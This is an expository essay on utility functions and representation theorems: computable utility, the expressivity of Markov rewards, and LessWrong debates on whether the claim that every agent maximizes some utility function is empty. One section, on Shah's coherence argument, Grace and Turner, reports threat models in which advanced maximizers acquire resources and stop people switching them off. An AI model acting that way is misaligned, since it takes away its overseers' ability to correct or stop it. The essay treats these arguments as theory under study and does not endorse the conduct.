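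The programs consist of "if … then … else" statements over finitely many true-or-false tests. They have no loops, so the language is far from Turing-complete. With $n$ tests there are $2^n$ combinations of results, and each program is equivalent to a list of what the agent would do under each combination. For example, with the single test "the price is below $600", the program "buy if low, else hold" becomes the pair (buy, hold).

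The main axiom, cancellation, compares collections of programs. Consider these two:

- "always buy" and "always hold";
- "buy if low, else hold" and "hold if low, else buy".

One collection contains the programs "always buy" and "always hold", and another contains "buy if low, else hold" and "hold if low, else buy". Whether or not the price is low, one program in each collection buys and the other holds, so the two collections have the same total expected utility. An expected utility maximizer therefore can't prefer "always buy" to "buy if low, else hold" and also prefer "always hold" to "hold if low, else buy". Cancellation forbids this combination of preferences.

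Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences over such programs have an expected utility representation if and only if they satisfy a version of this axiom. If the preferences are also complete, a single probability distribution and a single utility function are enough. If they are incomplete, the representation may need several, and the agent prefers one program to another only when it has higher expected utility under all of them.

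Many different combinations of utilities and probabilities can represent the same ranking. Suppose someone ranks "always buy" first, "buy if low, else hold" second, "hold if low, else buy" third and "always hold" last. Any utilities that put buying above holding fit this ranking when combined with any probability of a low price above one half. So someone who thinks a low price is barely more likely than not could have the same ranking as someone who is nearly sure of it.

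Because the options are pieces of text, two descriptions of the same fact can count as different tests. In a 1982 study, researchers asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 34 of 100 surgery patients and 22 of 100 radiation patients are alive after five years. Others read that 66 and 78 are dead. The other figures the two groups read were equivalent in the same way. Of those who read about survival, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. An economist who treats the two descriptions as one event cannot fit a person whose choice depends on which one she reads. In *Constructive Decision Theory* such a person can still maximize expected utility, as long as her theory of the world does not include the rule that 34 alive means 66 dead. We could handle Maurice similarly, with a test for which alternative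 he has turned down.

In their proof, Blume and colleagues first find utilities that vary with the state of the world, then remove the variation by choosing new outcomes. They argue that the result makes sense as an account of someone's beliefs and desires only if there is some reason outside the theory for describing the outcomes that way.

The theorem in *Constructive Decision Theory* also has the agent choose between programs, whereas in Tyler's claim the program is the utility function. The theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy an axiom, while Tyler's claim only requires the agent to be computable.

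### Goals for agents that act over time

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is usually Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the agent's latest action and the states just before and after it. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many researchers assume that this is enough to express any goal, an assumption called the reward hypothesis.

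*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) tested the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice wants to give Bob, a learning agent, a reward function that conveys a task. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of the trajectories Bob might follow. For each kind of task, the paper proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works.

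A small example shows why. Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, and each has a left and a right button. Alice wants him to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which way round. A Markov reward function can value a press only by the room and the button. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the total discounted reward from always pressing left or right in the first room, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the same for the second. The two acceptable policies are worth $x_L + y_R$ and $x_R + y_L$. The unacceptable ones are worth $x_L + y_L$ and $x_R + y_R$. Both pairs add up to

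$$x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R,$$

so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. A utility function that can see a whole trajectory has no trouble here, since it can give 1 to trajectories in which the buttons differ and 0 to the others.

Whether suitable rewards exist can depend on how strictly Alice wants them to match her task. Suppose she accepts every policy except pressing right in both rooms. If all three acceptable policies must be equally good, then pressing right twice must be equally good too, because the rewards from the two rooms are added. But if each acceptable policy only has to be better than the unacceptable one, she can give a reward of 1 for each left press and 0 for each right press. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists and report when none does, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

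None of this contradicts the representation theorem, which requires only that the agent's actual behaviour be optimal. To make a single policy optimal, Alice can use the reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy. This also works for far-sighted planners if Bob can always earn the next point. The difficulty arises when Alice also wants the rewards to rank other policies correctly.

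According to a later theorem by Bowling and colleagues, described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), preferences over policies can come from a Markov reward function if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same experience before two possible futures only multiplies the gap in value between them by a discount factor γ, so the gap can shrink but not reverse. Alice's preferences about the buttons break this rule, because she prefers right in the second room after pressing left in the first, and left after pressing right.

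Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. A reward function's meaning is the ordering of behaviour it produces, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two functions with quite different numbers can produce the same ordering. Their survey of ways to write down goals includes a recent proposal to represent goals as programs that produce rewards. Abel and Ho rate these programs as more expressive than Markov rewards, but Markov rewards have the practical advantage that planners can use dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

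Subramani and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, of 17 formalisms for specifying an agent's objective. By their definition, one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can produce. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, though these may be random. With 17 formalisms there are 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself, and Subramani and colleagues settle all of them. A few of the formalisms show how the limits change with the domain:

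| What the objective scores | An ordering it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Single steps, added up with a discount (Markov rewards) | Different buttons in the two rooms |
| Single steps, averaged over an endless life | Any preference about events that affect only the start of the life |
| Whole trajectories, as true or false (linear temporal logic) | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
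| Whole trajectories, with any number | Success with probability at least one half, and no credit for more |
| Policies, with any number | Certain orderings in which one goal has absolute priority over another |

Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about time, with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A single statement in it cannot rank three deterministic policies, because each policy leads to a single trajectory and the statement is either true or false of that trajectory. With only two possible scores, at least two of the three policies must tie.

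The fourth row is the domain that Dewey uses, without his requirement that a program compute the function. Some orderings are still missing, because an expected utility is always an average over trajectories. The orderings missing from the last row are like those of the woman who would not risk death for a dollar, and no assignment of real numbers can reproduce them all. Only one of the 17 formalisms can express every ordering of policies, and it does so by writing the ordering down directly.

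Markov reward functions can express exactly as much as utility functions on whole trajectories if we can apply any function we like to the total reward before taking the average. The proof chooses the rewards so that every trajectory has a different total. For example, suppose an agent has two actions, with rewards 1 and 2, and each reward counts for a tenth as much as the one before. If it takes the first action, then the second, then the first twice more, its total begins 1.211, and the digits show which actions it took, in order. Because we can recover the trajectory from the total, the function applied to the total can assign each trajectory any utility.

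Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness, but they only "suspect" that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and they acknowledge that they did not assess the trade-off.

### Utility functions that no program can compute

The formalisms in that comparison allow any function from trajectories to numbers, including functions that no program can calculate. Tyler's claim restricts utility functions to programs. This rules out little for finite lives, since a finite table can list the utility of every history, at least if we round the numbers. It rules out more for endless histories, because a program must be able to determine the utility from a finite part of the history. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* notes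 that every computable function is continuous.

Suppose an agent can press a button each day, and its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. If the agent presses the button on day 5, a program can return 1 that day. But however many days pass without a press, the utility could still be 1 or 0, so no program can compute this utility function on endless histories. Shrinking the utility towards 0 for later presses would make it computable, as weighting the mismatches did for Dewey's function.

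The restriction excludes the goal of having the button pressed at some time, but it doesn't exclude any computable behaviour. An agent that presses the button on the first day because of this goal is still computable, so the weighted version of the wrapper gives a computable utility function that the agent maximizes. But this function rewards the agent for following its program, which is unrelated to why it pressed the button.

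*A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* examines when we can compute a utility function from an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but generally gives no method for finding it. This matters to a scientist who wants to predict choices by calculating expected utilities, especially when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such as all sums of money.

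The computable version of the theorem adds one condition to the axioms. The agent's preferences must be continuous, and for any simple gamble, meaning one with finitely many outcomes whose probabilities are fractions, an algorithm must be able to list what the agent considers strictly better and what it considers strictly worse. If this condition and the axioms hold, a computable utility function represents the preferences.

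The method refines the traveller's choice between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and we want to find the utility of Bangkok. We offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Cardiff and a 1/2 chance of Amsterdam. He prefers Bangkok, so its utility is above 1/2. He prefers the lottery when the chance of Cardiff rises to 7/8, so Bangkok's utility is below 7/8. Further offers narrow the bounds around 3/4 as tightly as we like. We may never be able to confirm that the utility is exactly 3/4, though, because an algorithm that lists only strict preferences would search forever for one between two equally good options.

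The theorem has only a partial converse. A computable utility function is known to guarantee preferences of this kind when the set of outcomes is computably compact, which means that a program can reduce certain infinite coverings of the set to finite ones. It is not known whether this holds without that condition. The theorem also does not cover the agent that only wants to maximize its chance of ever pressing the button. Its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they are not continuous. The later the first press comes, the longer the history matches one in which the button is never pressed, yet the agent gives every history with a press the highest utility and the history without one the lowest.

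Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, considers this a reason to give up utility functions as the basic object. He argues against "reductive utility", the view that a utility function is a computable function on complete descriptions of the universe in terms of our best physics. He objects that people care about things like human welfare and should not have to rewrite their values whenever physicists discover a new kind of particle. He also objects that the computability requirement rules out wanting someone to press the button at some time, which seems a sensible thing to want.

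Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns a probability and a desirability to propositions and need not mention complete worlds at all. The desirability $V$ of a proposition plays the role of expected utility given that the proposition is true. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

In the button case, suppose there is a 1/2 chance that nobody ever presses it, a 1/4 chance that someone first presses it on day 1, a 1/8 chance for day 2 and so on. The desirability of "nobody has pressed it in the first $n$ days" is the chance that someone presses it later, given that nobody has so far:

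$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-(n+1)} + \tfrac12} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^n}.$$

The desirability is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. We can compute all of these values, even though the utility function on complete histories is uncomputable. An agent that uses only the desirabilities can therefore decide what to do.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that the example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a random computer program at the beginning of time and presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. We can compute the probability of any finite history by running programs for as many steps as the history has days. But the probability that someone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable. So the desirabilities can be uncomputable even when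 the probabilities of all finite histories are computable.

Kosoy agreed that the problem about physics is real, but did not think it was a reason to give up utility functions. In her view, the function can use whatever concepts the agent cares about, such as people, and new physics can enter as a more detailed model of how those things behave. She also considered discontinuous utility functions poorly motivated, because they remove the guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Demski answered that he wanted to cover as many coherent preferences as possible, so as not to rule out any that humans have. He suggested that an agent without an optimal policy could instead aim to keep its losses bounded, but said he had not yet tested the idea.

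Kosoy's objection gives strong reason to doubt that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework makes such goals computable in general. It does not show that the goals are incoherent, and Demski's example shows that an agent can sometimes pursue one without computing its utility on any complete history.

Another participant in the discussion suggested shrinking the domain. To express this goal, a utility function needs only two possible inputs, "someone presses the button at some time" and "nobody ever does". A program that returns 1 for one and 0 for the other is about as simple as a program can be. The remaining difficulty is judging how likely it is that someone will press the button. Demski replied that this abandons the view he was attacking, that utility is a function of complete worlds.

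## Whether a description that fits every agent says anything

If utility may depend on the complete history, every computable agent maximizes some utility function, however it behaves. Critics turn this generality into an objection:

1. Every pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function.
2. A hypothesis that fits every pattern of behaviour predicts nothing about behaviour.
3. So the hypothesis that something maximizes expected utility predicts nothing about its behaviour.

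The first premise is the representation theorem without the restriction to computable agents. (Dropping the restriction does no harm here, because a utility function that need not be a program can copy an agent that is not one.)

The second premise is false as it stands, because a hypothesis can exclude nothing and still make some behaviour more likely. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time could produce any sequence of tosses, yet knowing about the bias is very useful to someone betting on it. But "it maximizes some utility function" makes no behaviour more likely until we add an assumption about which utility functions to expect, and the theorem doesn't provide one. So the conclusion holds for the hypothesis on its own.

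A utility function of this sort can be worth describing even if it is useless for prediction, because it refutes the claim that human behaviour does not optimize any utility function. When a LessWrong commenter complained that one such function makes no predictions, its defender replied that he had offered it only as a counterexample, because someone had made that claim.

### Driving a choice and labelling it

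One of Tyler's critics called his construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The critic objected that we find out which action gets utility 1 by seeing what the agent does. A number we can calculate only after the action cannot have helped to choose it.

This is right about a utility function made from a recording, such as the one AI Impacts describes, which rates the history that actually happened above all others. A function made from yesterday's recording of a Roomba doesn't help predict what it will do today. But Tyler's wrapper contains the Roomba's program and can run it before the Roomba moves. He told the critic that he was taking an existing model of an agent and converting it into one that uses utilities, which is not circular.

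The critic also had a better argument, which concerned how the wrapper works. It computes what the program would do, gives that action utility 1, and then picks the action with utility 1. He thought the last two steps were irrelevant. If he stuck a hamburger on his car, he would still have a car, but the hamburger would play no part in making it one. Tyler replied that the proof requires a utility maximizer, and without those steps the machine would not be one.

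Suppose we build the wrapper around a Roomba's program. If we replace its utility function with one that rewards copying a robot lawnmower, the machine behaves like a lawnmower, so the utilities do have an effect, as Tyler says. But if we instead remove the utilities and the maximizer, and connect the Roomba's program straight to the wheels, the behaviour doesn't change. The critic is therefore right that the program had already settled what to do, and the wrapper's utility function only labels that choice. The umbrella walker's utility function does drive her choice, because without her three utilities she has only a forecast, which doesn't settle whether to carry an umbrella.

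Another commenter, drawing on reinforcement learning, suggested that what Tyler called a utility function was really something like a policy. This is almost literally true of the wrapper. We can recover the agent function from the version that counts mismatches by finding the action that adds no penalty after each history, so the utility function and the policy contain the same information.

The commenter had in mind a function that assigns a number to each state of the world. The expected utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

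$$EU(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,U(s'),$$

where $s'$ runs over the states that might come next. Here $P$ describes how the world works and $U$ describes what the agent likes, so we can change one and keep the other. The commenter pointed out that we can estimate such a $U$ from a limited sample of behaviour and then predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has watched it. With only a policy, we would in general have to watch the agent in every situation.

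For example, suppose we know that the umbrella walker's utilities are 10 for being dry and free, 5 for dry but encumbered, and 0 for wet. A shop starts selling a tiny umbrella that is no trouble to carry but fails in half of all showers. If the chance of rain is 0.6, she has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 chance of staying dry with it, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 for the ordinary umbrella and 4 for none. We can predict that she will take the tiny umbrella, although she has never seen one. We couldn't predict this from a table of her past choices between taking the old umbrella and leaving it, because the table has no row for the new one.

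Someone replied that a person's state space is the whole universe, which contains clocks, so a utility function over states can still depend on the time. A defender of the construction gave the example of a subject with a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on October 8, 2011. Restricting utility to states therefore achieves little if the states include clocks and records of everything the agent has done.

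### Universal computers and thermostats that share a boiler

Tyler's main reply was that calling the description empty is like calling a universal computer useless to scientists because it can be made to predict anything. Turing machines can represent any serial computer, and nobody thinks this makes them uninteresting.

The analogy is good, but it supports less than Tyler wanted. A meteorologist can use a computer to forecast the weather because she runs a particular program on it. She can't tell whether to expect rain just from the fact that some program would output tomorrow's weather. Similarly, we may learn a lot about an agent from its particular utility function, but we learn nothing from the fact that it has one.

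Tyler also argued that a common format is useful in itself. Once we have utility functions for several agents, we can compare and combine them, and apply the tools of economics. His opponent objected that those tools assume roughly rational agents, and that a model without utilities would probably be simpler.

We can test this with two thermostats that share a boiler. One turns the heating on below 19 degrees and the other below 21. Suppose we write each as a wrapper that loses one point whenever the action differs from its program's, and add the two functions together. Below 19 degrees both programs turn the heating on, and from 21 degrees upwards both turn it off. In between, either action loses one point, so the combined function scores them equally. We learn only that the thermostats disagree between 19 and 21 degrees, which was already clear from their programs.

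Now suppose we describe them with utilities for the temperature $T$ instead, $-(T-19)^2$ and $-(T-21)^2$. The sum is

$$-2(T-20)^2 - 2,$$

which is highest at 20 degrees. This time we get a compromise, because each function specifies how much worse one temperature is than another. The wrappers contain no such information. (Even here we have assumed that a point of utility counts the same for both thermostats. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so this is an extra assumption.)

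Tyler added that many agents naturally use something like utilities internally, including companies, many artificial agents and, to some extent, animal brains. If so, that is a good reason to model those agents with utility functions. But Tyler's claim is an empirical one about particular agents, and the representation theorem doesn't support it.

### Stating one's own preferences

People also use utility functions to say what they want. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant accepted that utility functions on whole histories do not constrain our predictions, but thought they were still needed to represent preferences we might have. A utilitarian, for instance, can define a history's utility as the sum of everyone's happiness in it.

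A wide domain is an advantage for this purpose. Suppose you can lie or tell the truth, and nobody will believe you either way. If utility depends only on the consequences, the two options tie. A follower of Kant thinks lying is worse, and we can express this by letting utility depend on the act itself and subtracting a point for each lie. (This does not fully capture the Kantian view, since a maximizer of this function would tell one lie now to avoid telling two later.)

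The emptiness objection has little force here, because writing down a particular utility function rules out a great many others. The wrapper, though, is as useless for deciding what to do as it is for prediction. It can't help you decide whether to lie, for example, because it assigns utility 1 to whatever you are going to do.

### The twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah used the objection against an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A system much more intelligent than us would make no such mistakes that we could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Such maximizers are dangerous, because almost any goal would give them a reason to acquire resources and stop us from switching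 them off.

Shah replied that the danger comes from agents that pursue goals, and not every utility maximizer does. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A". Each maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to what it does and 0 to everything else, and neither has any use for extra resources. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that, because some behaviour is harmless, a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply that an agent is dangerous.

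People also worry that a powerful maximizer could cause a catastrophe if its utility function were even slightly wrong. Shah pointed out that this too depends on the kind of function. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The only harm from that error would be a sore toe. The worry makes more sense when the error concerns something general, such as whether people care about their experiences matching reality.

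Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fill the gap. In a universe without chance, which an AI could predict perfectly, most of their axioms would have nothing to apply to, leaving transitivity as the main requirement. Shah thought it should seem very odd that transitivity could imply an AI killing everyone.

Shah still thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he based this on facts about people and economies, which can't be derived from a theorem about rational choice. He also expected that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo judged Shah broadly correct but found the issue more complex than Shah had suggested. One reviewer of Shah's post agreed with its logic but doubted that anyone had made the mistake. He took the original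 claim to be that if an agent pursues goals, then expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it.

### Pressure on incoherent agents

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to prove, for two reasons. One is the gap in the second premise, since coherence can matter without excluding any behaviour, as long as it changes how likely different behaviours are.

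Whether it changes them depends on the domain. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left or right. If it goes left first, it ends up in a locked room whatever it does next. If it goes right first, it reaches a corridor that leads to a kitchen on the left and a garden on the right. We know nothing about its utilities, so we treat them as independent random draws from the same distribution.

If utility depends only on where the agent ends up, each of the three possible places is equally likely to be the best. Two of them lie beyond the corridor, so there is a 2/3 chance that the agent goes right first. If utility depends on the sequence of moves, two of the four possible sequences begin with each move. The chance is then 1/2, so knowing that the agent is a maximizer doesn't help us predict its first move.

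Alex Turner has proved theorems about cases like the first one. When rewards for states are drawn at random in this way and the agent is sufficiently far-sighted, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more final states within reach. The twitching robot is still possible, but its reward function is unusual. One objection is that nobody chooses reward functions at random.

Grace also argues that looking coherent from outside is different from being coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily chatting, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. Both cars behave the same way, but we expect the second one to move once the argument is over.

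She applies this to an imaginary assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes the person cannot attend. Some utility function rates this exact sequence of purchases above all others. But if the program really contains preferences for saving money and for a better membership, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change even though that utility function fits its behaviour. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors may do better than it does.

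Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, although that would be just as coherent. An agent that stops working against itself will also have more effect on the world.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Shah's argument that coherence has no bearing on how AI systems will behave. But it relies on assumptions that the representation theorem does not provide. The agent must have something like internal preferences, separate from its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and these must start out being about fairly ordinary things. Grace notes that an agent which values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change,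 because it is already coherent. She also says that we don't know how strong the pressure is, though it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

A more recent critic of Shah argued that training discourages circular trades. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, but three cents less. One could say that it values histories that contain such circles, but a training process that scores later outcomes will penalize these trades, so it won't produce an agent like that. Another commenter accepted this argument but said it adds the premise Shah had said was missing, a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes.

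### Agents that nobody can exploit

The agent with the apple is exploitable because it will accept a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility. He rejects all three claims that he finds the argument needs: that any agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that it is informative to know that a system acts like an expected utility maximizer.

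The first claim fails for continuity. The woman who will not accept any risk of death, however small, for an extra dollar will pay a penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, or a risk of one in a billion or one in a trillion. She gets a lower risk of death for her penny, so she has no guaranteed loss, even if the bargain may look like a bad one. Elliott Thornley argues more broadly, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. He specifically denies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows this.

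Against the second claim, Bales observes that successful institutions can be exploitable. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Under majority voting, a group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet many company boards in highly competitive markets decide by majority vote. Presumably these cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has other advantages.

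Bales thinks the same could be true of AI systems. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and can offer the necessary trades. Coherent preferences are also little protection against fraud, threats or people who know more about the stock market. For an agent with a detailed picture of the world, calculating expected utilities exactly would take an impractical amount of computation, and effort spent on removing inconsistencies could have gone into improving the system in other ways. He concludes that developers and competition will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, but not necessarily very close to it.

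These are judgments about drawbacks and benefits, and someone who expects far more intense competition could weigh them differently. The third claim fails however we weigh them, because we can redescribe the outcomes, as with Maurice, this time by adding dates. An agent that pays to trade in a circle is still a maximizer if it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3. So even if a system did have to act like an expected utility maximizer to avoid exploitation, we could infer nothing from that about what it will do.

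### What has to be held fixed

Bales's remedy is to limit both the utility functions and the probabilities we may attribute to the agent. Limiting only one is not enough. If we fix the umbrella walker's utilities at 5, 0 and 10, and she leaves her umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, we can still call her a maximizer who doesn't believe the forecast.

We can exclude some behaviour without knowing her utilities, however, if we know that she believes the forecast and that she cares only about the three outcomes. Suppose she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 40 per cent and when it is 80 per cent, but leaves it at home when it is 60 per cent. Write $L(p)$ for the expected utility of leaving it when the chance of rain is $p$. Since $L$ is a weighted average of the utilities of getting wet and of staying dry and free,

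$$L(0.6) = \frac{L(0.4) + L(0.8)}{2}.$$

If taking the umbrella is strictly better than leaving it at both 40 and 80 per cent, it must also be strictly better at 60 per cent. So no utilities for the three outcomes make this pattern of choices uniquely best. We could allow the pattern by letting utility depend on the forecast as well as the outcome, but that would give up the restriction.

The problem shows up only when we know what she does under several forecasts. In a discussion of Shah's post, one reviewer argued that the claim that everything maximizes expected utility works less well once we specify what a system would do in situations that don't arise. Shah agreed that the claim is then no longer vacuous. This seems to concede too much, because the wrapper that counts mismatches already reproduces what an agent would do after every possible history, including those that never happen.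 Knowing how an agent would behave in other situations lets us test the framework only if we also limit what the agent's utility can depend on.

The reviewer's example was the bacterium *E. coli* searching for food. If we assume that food is limited and that the bacterium's use of energy matters only as a means to getting more food, we can work out how an efficient bacterium would swim. The prediction could be wrong, and that would teach us something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it. Shah accepted this. He thought the necessary assumptions are often easy to find for a particular system, and he was objecting to abstract arguments that leave them out.

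Once we have such assumptions, most of our conclusions may come from them rather than from the mathematics of expected utility. Bales asks whether we would learn more from knowing what an AI system is likely to want than from the mathematics. He suspects that both are useful, and recommends using several kinds of model together. The mathematics does contribute in the umbrella case, at least, since we need the formula for $L$ to get from three outcomes and a trusted forecast to the conclusion about the 60 per cent day.

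The emptiness objection is therefore correct about the unrestricted claim that an agent maximizes some utility function. The claim has content only if we restrict what the agent believes, what its utility may depend on, or which utility functions we consider likely. Bales suggests that we might expect relatively simple utility functions, which would restrict the claim even when utility may depend on the complete history.

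## How to measure the size of a utility function

Bales suggests that we expect utility functions to be relatively simple, but this restricts an agent's behaviour only if we can measure simplicity. We could count the entries in a table of the function's values, find the length of the shortest program that computes it, or combine a program's length with its running time. For the same agent, the wrapper's utility function can be a thousand times larger than the agent function when we count entries, but almost exactly the same size when we compare programs.

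### Counting entries

The size of a lookup table is the number of items in the function's domain. If each entry is one of $k$ values, a table for a domain $D$ takes $|D| \log_2 k$ bits.

Consider an agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and a life of 10 steps. As long as it follows its own rule, its table needs only one row for each sequence of observations it might have received so far. There is one such sequence before the first action (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third, and so on:

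$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^9 = 2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023.$$

Each row contains one of two actions, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits.

A utility function on complete histories needs a bigger table. Each step has four combinations of action and observation, which makes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ histories to score. Dewey's function gives 1 to 1,024 of them, one for each sequence of ten observations, and 0 to the rest. Even at one bit per entry, this table is about 1,025 times as long as the agent's. The gap widens for longer lives:

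| Steps | Rows in the agent's table | Deterministic policies | Histories to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | $2^{1{,}023}$ | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$ | 1,099,511,627,776 |

(If we also want to record what the agent would do after a slip, its table for 10 steps needs 349,525 rows, about a third as many as the utility table.)

If we measure a utility function by the number of entries in its table, Sotala's phrase "insanely complex" fits the wrapper. But the number of entries depends only on the function's domain. A function that gives every history a utility of 0 needs as many entries as Dewey's, while a function of the last observation alone needs two. Counting entries therefore can't distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary list.

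### Measuring the shortest program

Description length can. For a programming language $L$,

$$K_L(x) = \min\{|p| : p \text{ is a program in } L \text{ that produces } x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. To produce a function, a program has to return the right output for every permitted input. A thermostat's program is equally short whether it runs for 10 steps or 20, although its table becomes a thousand times longer.

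Most agents, unlike thermostats, have no description much shorter than their table. There are fewer than $2^{1013}$ programs shorter than 1,013 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the 10-step policies has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its table. If we filled in the 1,023 rows by tossing a coin, we would almost certainly get an agent with no short description.

No program can calculate $K$ for every input. The length of any program that outputs the input is an upper limit on $K$, but there is no general way to find out whether a shorter program exists. *Algorithmic Information Theory* warns that a file compressor such as gzip does not approximate $K$. For example, a compressor that looks for repeated patterns would miss the short program that prints the digits of pi.

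### Why the wrapper adds only a constant

Take the shortest program for an agent $M$. To turn it into a program for the utility function that counts mismatches, we add a few lines of Python that check a history against it. These lines are the same for every agent, so

$$K(U_M) \le K(M) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added code.

We can also go in the other direction. Let $P$ be a planner with fixed beliefs, a fixed length of life and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Given a program for a utility function, it works out which action has the highest expected utility after any history. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states the general principle: the description length of a program's output is at most that of its input plus that of the program, give or take a constant. Here the input is a utility function $U$ and the output is the agent function, so

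$$K(M) \le K(U) + K(P) + c'.$$

This applies to every utility function that makes the planner behave like $M$, including ones that look nothing like a wrapper. If $K_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest such function, then

$$K(M) - K(P) - c' \;\le\; K_{\min} \;\le\; K(M) + c.$$

Since the planner is fixed, the two lengths are equal up to a constant. (Longer utility functions can represent the same agent, because we can always add details that never affect a choice.)

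We have to fix the planner before we can measure the size of a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the policy $\pi$. Because this planner already specifies the whole policy, it can be paired with a reward function that is 0 everywhere, which takes almost no code. They prove that this pair and the greedy planner with $R_\pi$ are both within a constant of the length of the shortest pair that produces $\pi$. So we can't learn anything about the agent from the length of its utility function alone.

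Complexity can also be hidden in an agent's beliefs. Suppose utility is 1 if the last reading is warm and 0 if it is cold, and the agent believes the last reading will be warm exactly when all its actions match $M$'s. The agent will then do whatever $M$ does, even though its utility function has only two entries, because the description of $M$ is in its beliefs.

### A new file format

Tyler used the first of these inequalities to argue, against Sotala, that the utility function need not be "insanely complex", because a utility-based model can be only slightly longer than the simplest model of the agent. He is right if we measure complexity by program length. The shortest program for a person may be enormous, but then almost all of the utility function's length comes from describing the person rather than from the wrapper.

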